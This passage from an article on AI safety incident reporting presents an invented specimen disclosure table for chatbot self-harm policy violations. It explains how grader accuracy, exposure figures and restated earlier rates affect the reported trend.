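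Counting near misses as well as harmful incidents provides more data. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. But the errors that often come close to hurting one patient may have little in common with a failure that kills thousands. A government worried about such a failure also needs evidence about what a model can do and whether its safeguards would work.

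### A specimen disclosure

Companies already publish some of what a good disclosure needs. Waymo releases both crashes and miles, whereas Anthropic gives its number of banned accounts without a usage figure. OpenAI's July 2026 study of its own models describes its categories, sample sizes and exclusions, but not the total number of replies, the number flagged or the graders' error rates. This invented example for a chatbot includes all of these:

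| Item | Disclosure for July–September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition | Replies that give unsafe help with self-harm under the provider's rules of 1 March 2026. These are policy violations, whether or not anyone came to harm |
| Unit | Assistant turns |
| Exposure | 40 billion turns, up from 25 billion in April–June |
| Sampling | Simple random sample of 2 million turns from the whole period |
| Count | The AI grader flagged 200 turns, and human reviewers confirmed 120 |
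| Grader accuracy | The grader caught 400 of 500 known violations (80%) |
| Rate | 7.5 per 100,000 turns (95% interval 6.2 to 9.0) |
| Estimated total | 3 million violations (2.5 million to 3.6 million) |
| Exclusions | Business accounts, the API and temporary chats, which make up about 30% of all turns and are not in the exposure figure |
| Changes since last period | New grader from 1 July; same rules and products |
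| Restated earlier figure | April–June: 10.0 per 100,000 (8.5 to 11.7), first published as 6.0 |
| Change in rate | Rate ratio 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| Usage mix | At the April–June mix of topics, the new rate would be 8.4 |

Readers can check the rate by dividing the 120 confirmed violations by 0.8, which gives 150 in the sample, or 7.5 per 100,000. The interval allows for chance variation in both the count of confirmed violations and the test of the grader.

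The restated figure matters most for the trend. The provider originally published a rate of 6.0 for April–June, using an older grader and no correction for missed violations. Comparing that with 7.5 would wrongly suggest a 25% rise. The provider kept the earlier sample of 2 million turns and ran the new grader on it, and reviewers confirmed 160 violations. Corrected for missed violations in the same way as the newer figure, the earlier rate was 10.0, so the rate fell by 25% to 7.5.

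The usage-mix row shows that, with topics held constant, the rate fell from 10.0 to 8.4, or 16%. The rest of that fall came from people using the chatbot for safer topics. The estimated number of violations still rose by a fifth, from 2.5 million to 3 million, because use grew by 60%.

The grader's 80% catch rate is the least certain number, because it comes only from violations the company already knew about. If the grader catches only 60%, the two rates become 13.3 and 10.0 per 100,000, and the latest total becomes 4 million. The rate ratio is still 0.75, as long as the grader missed the same share in both periods.
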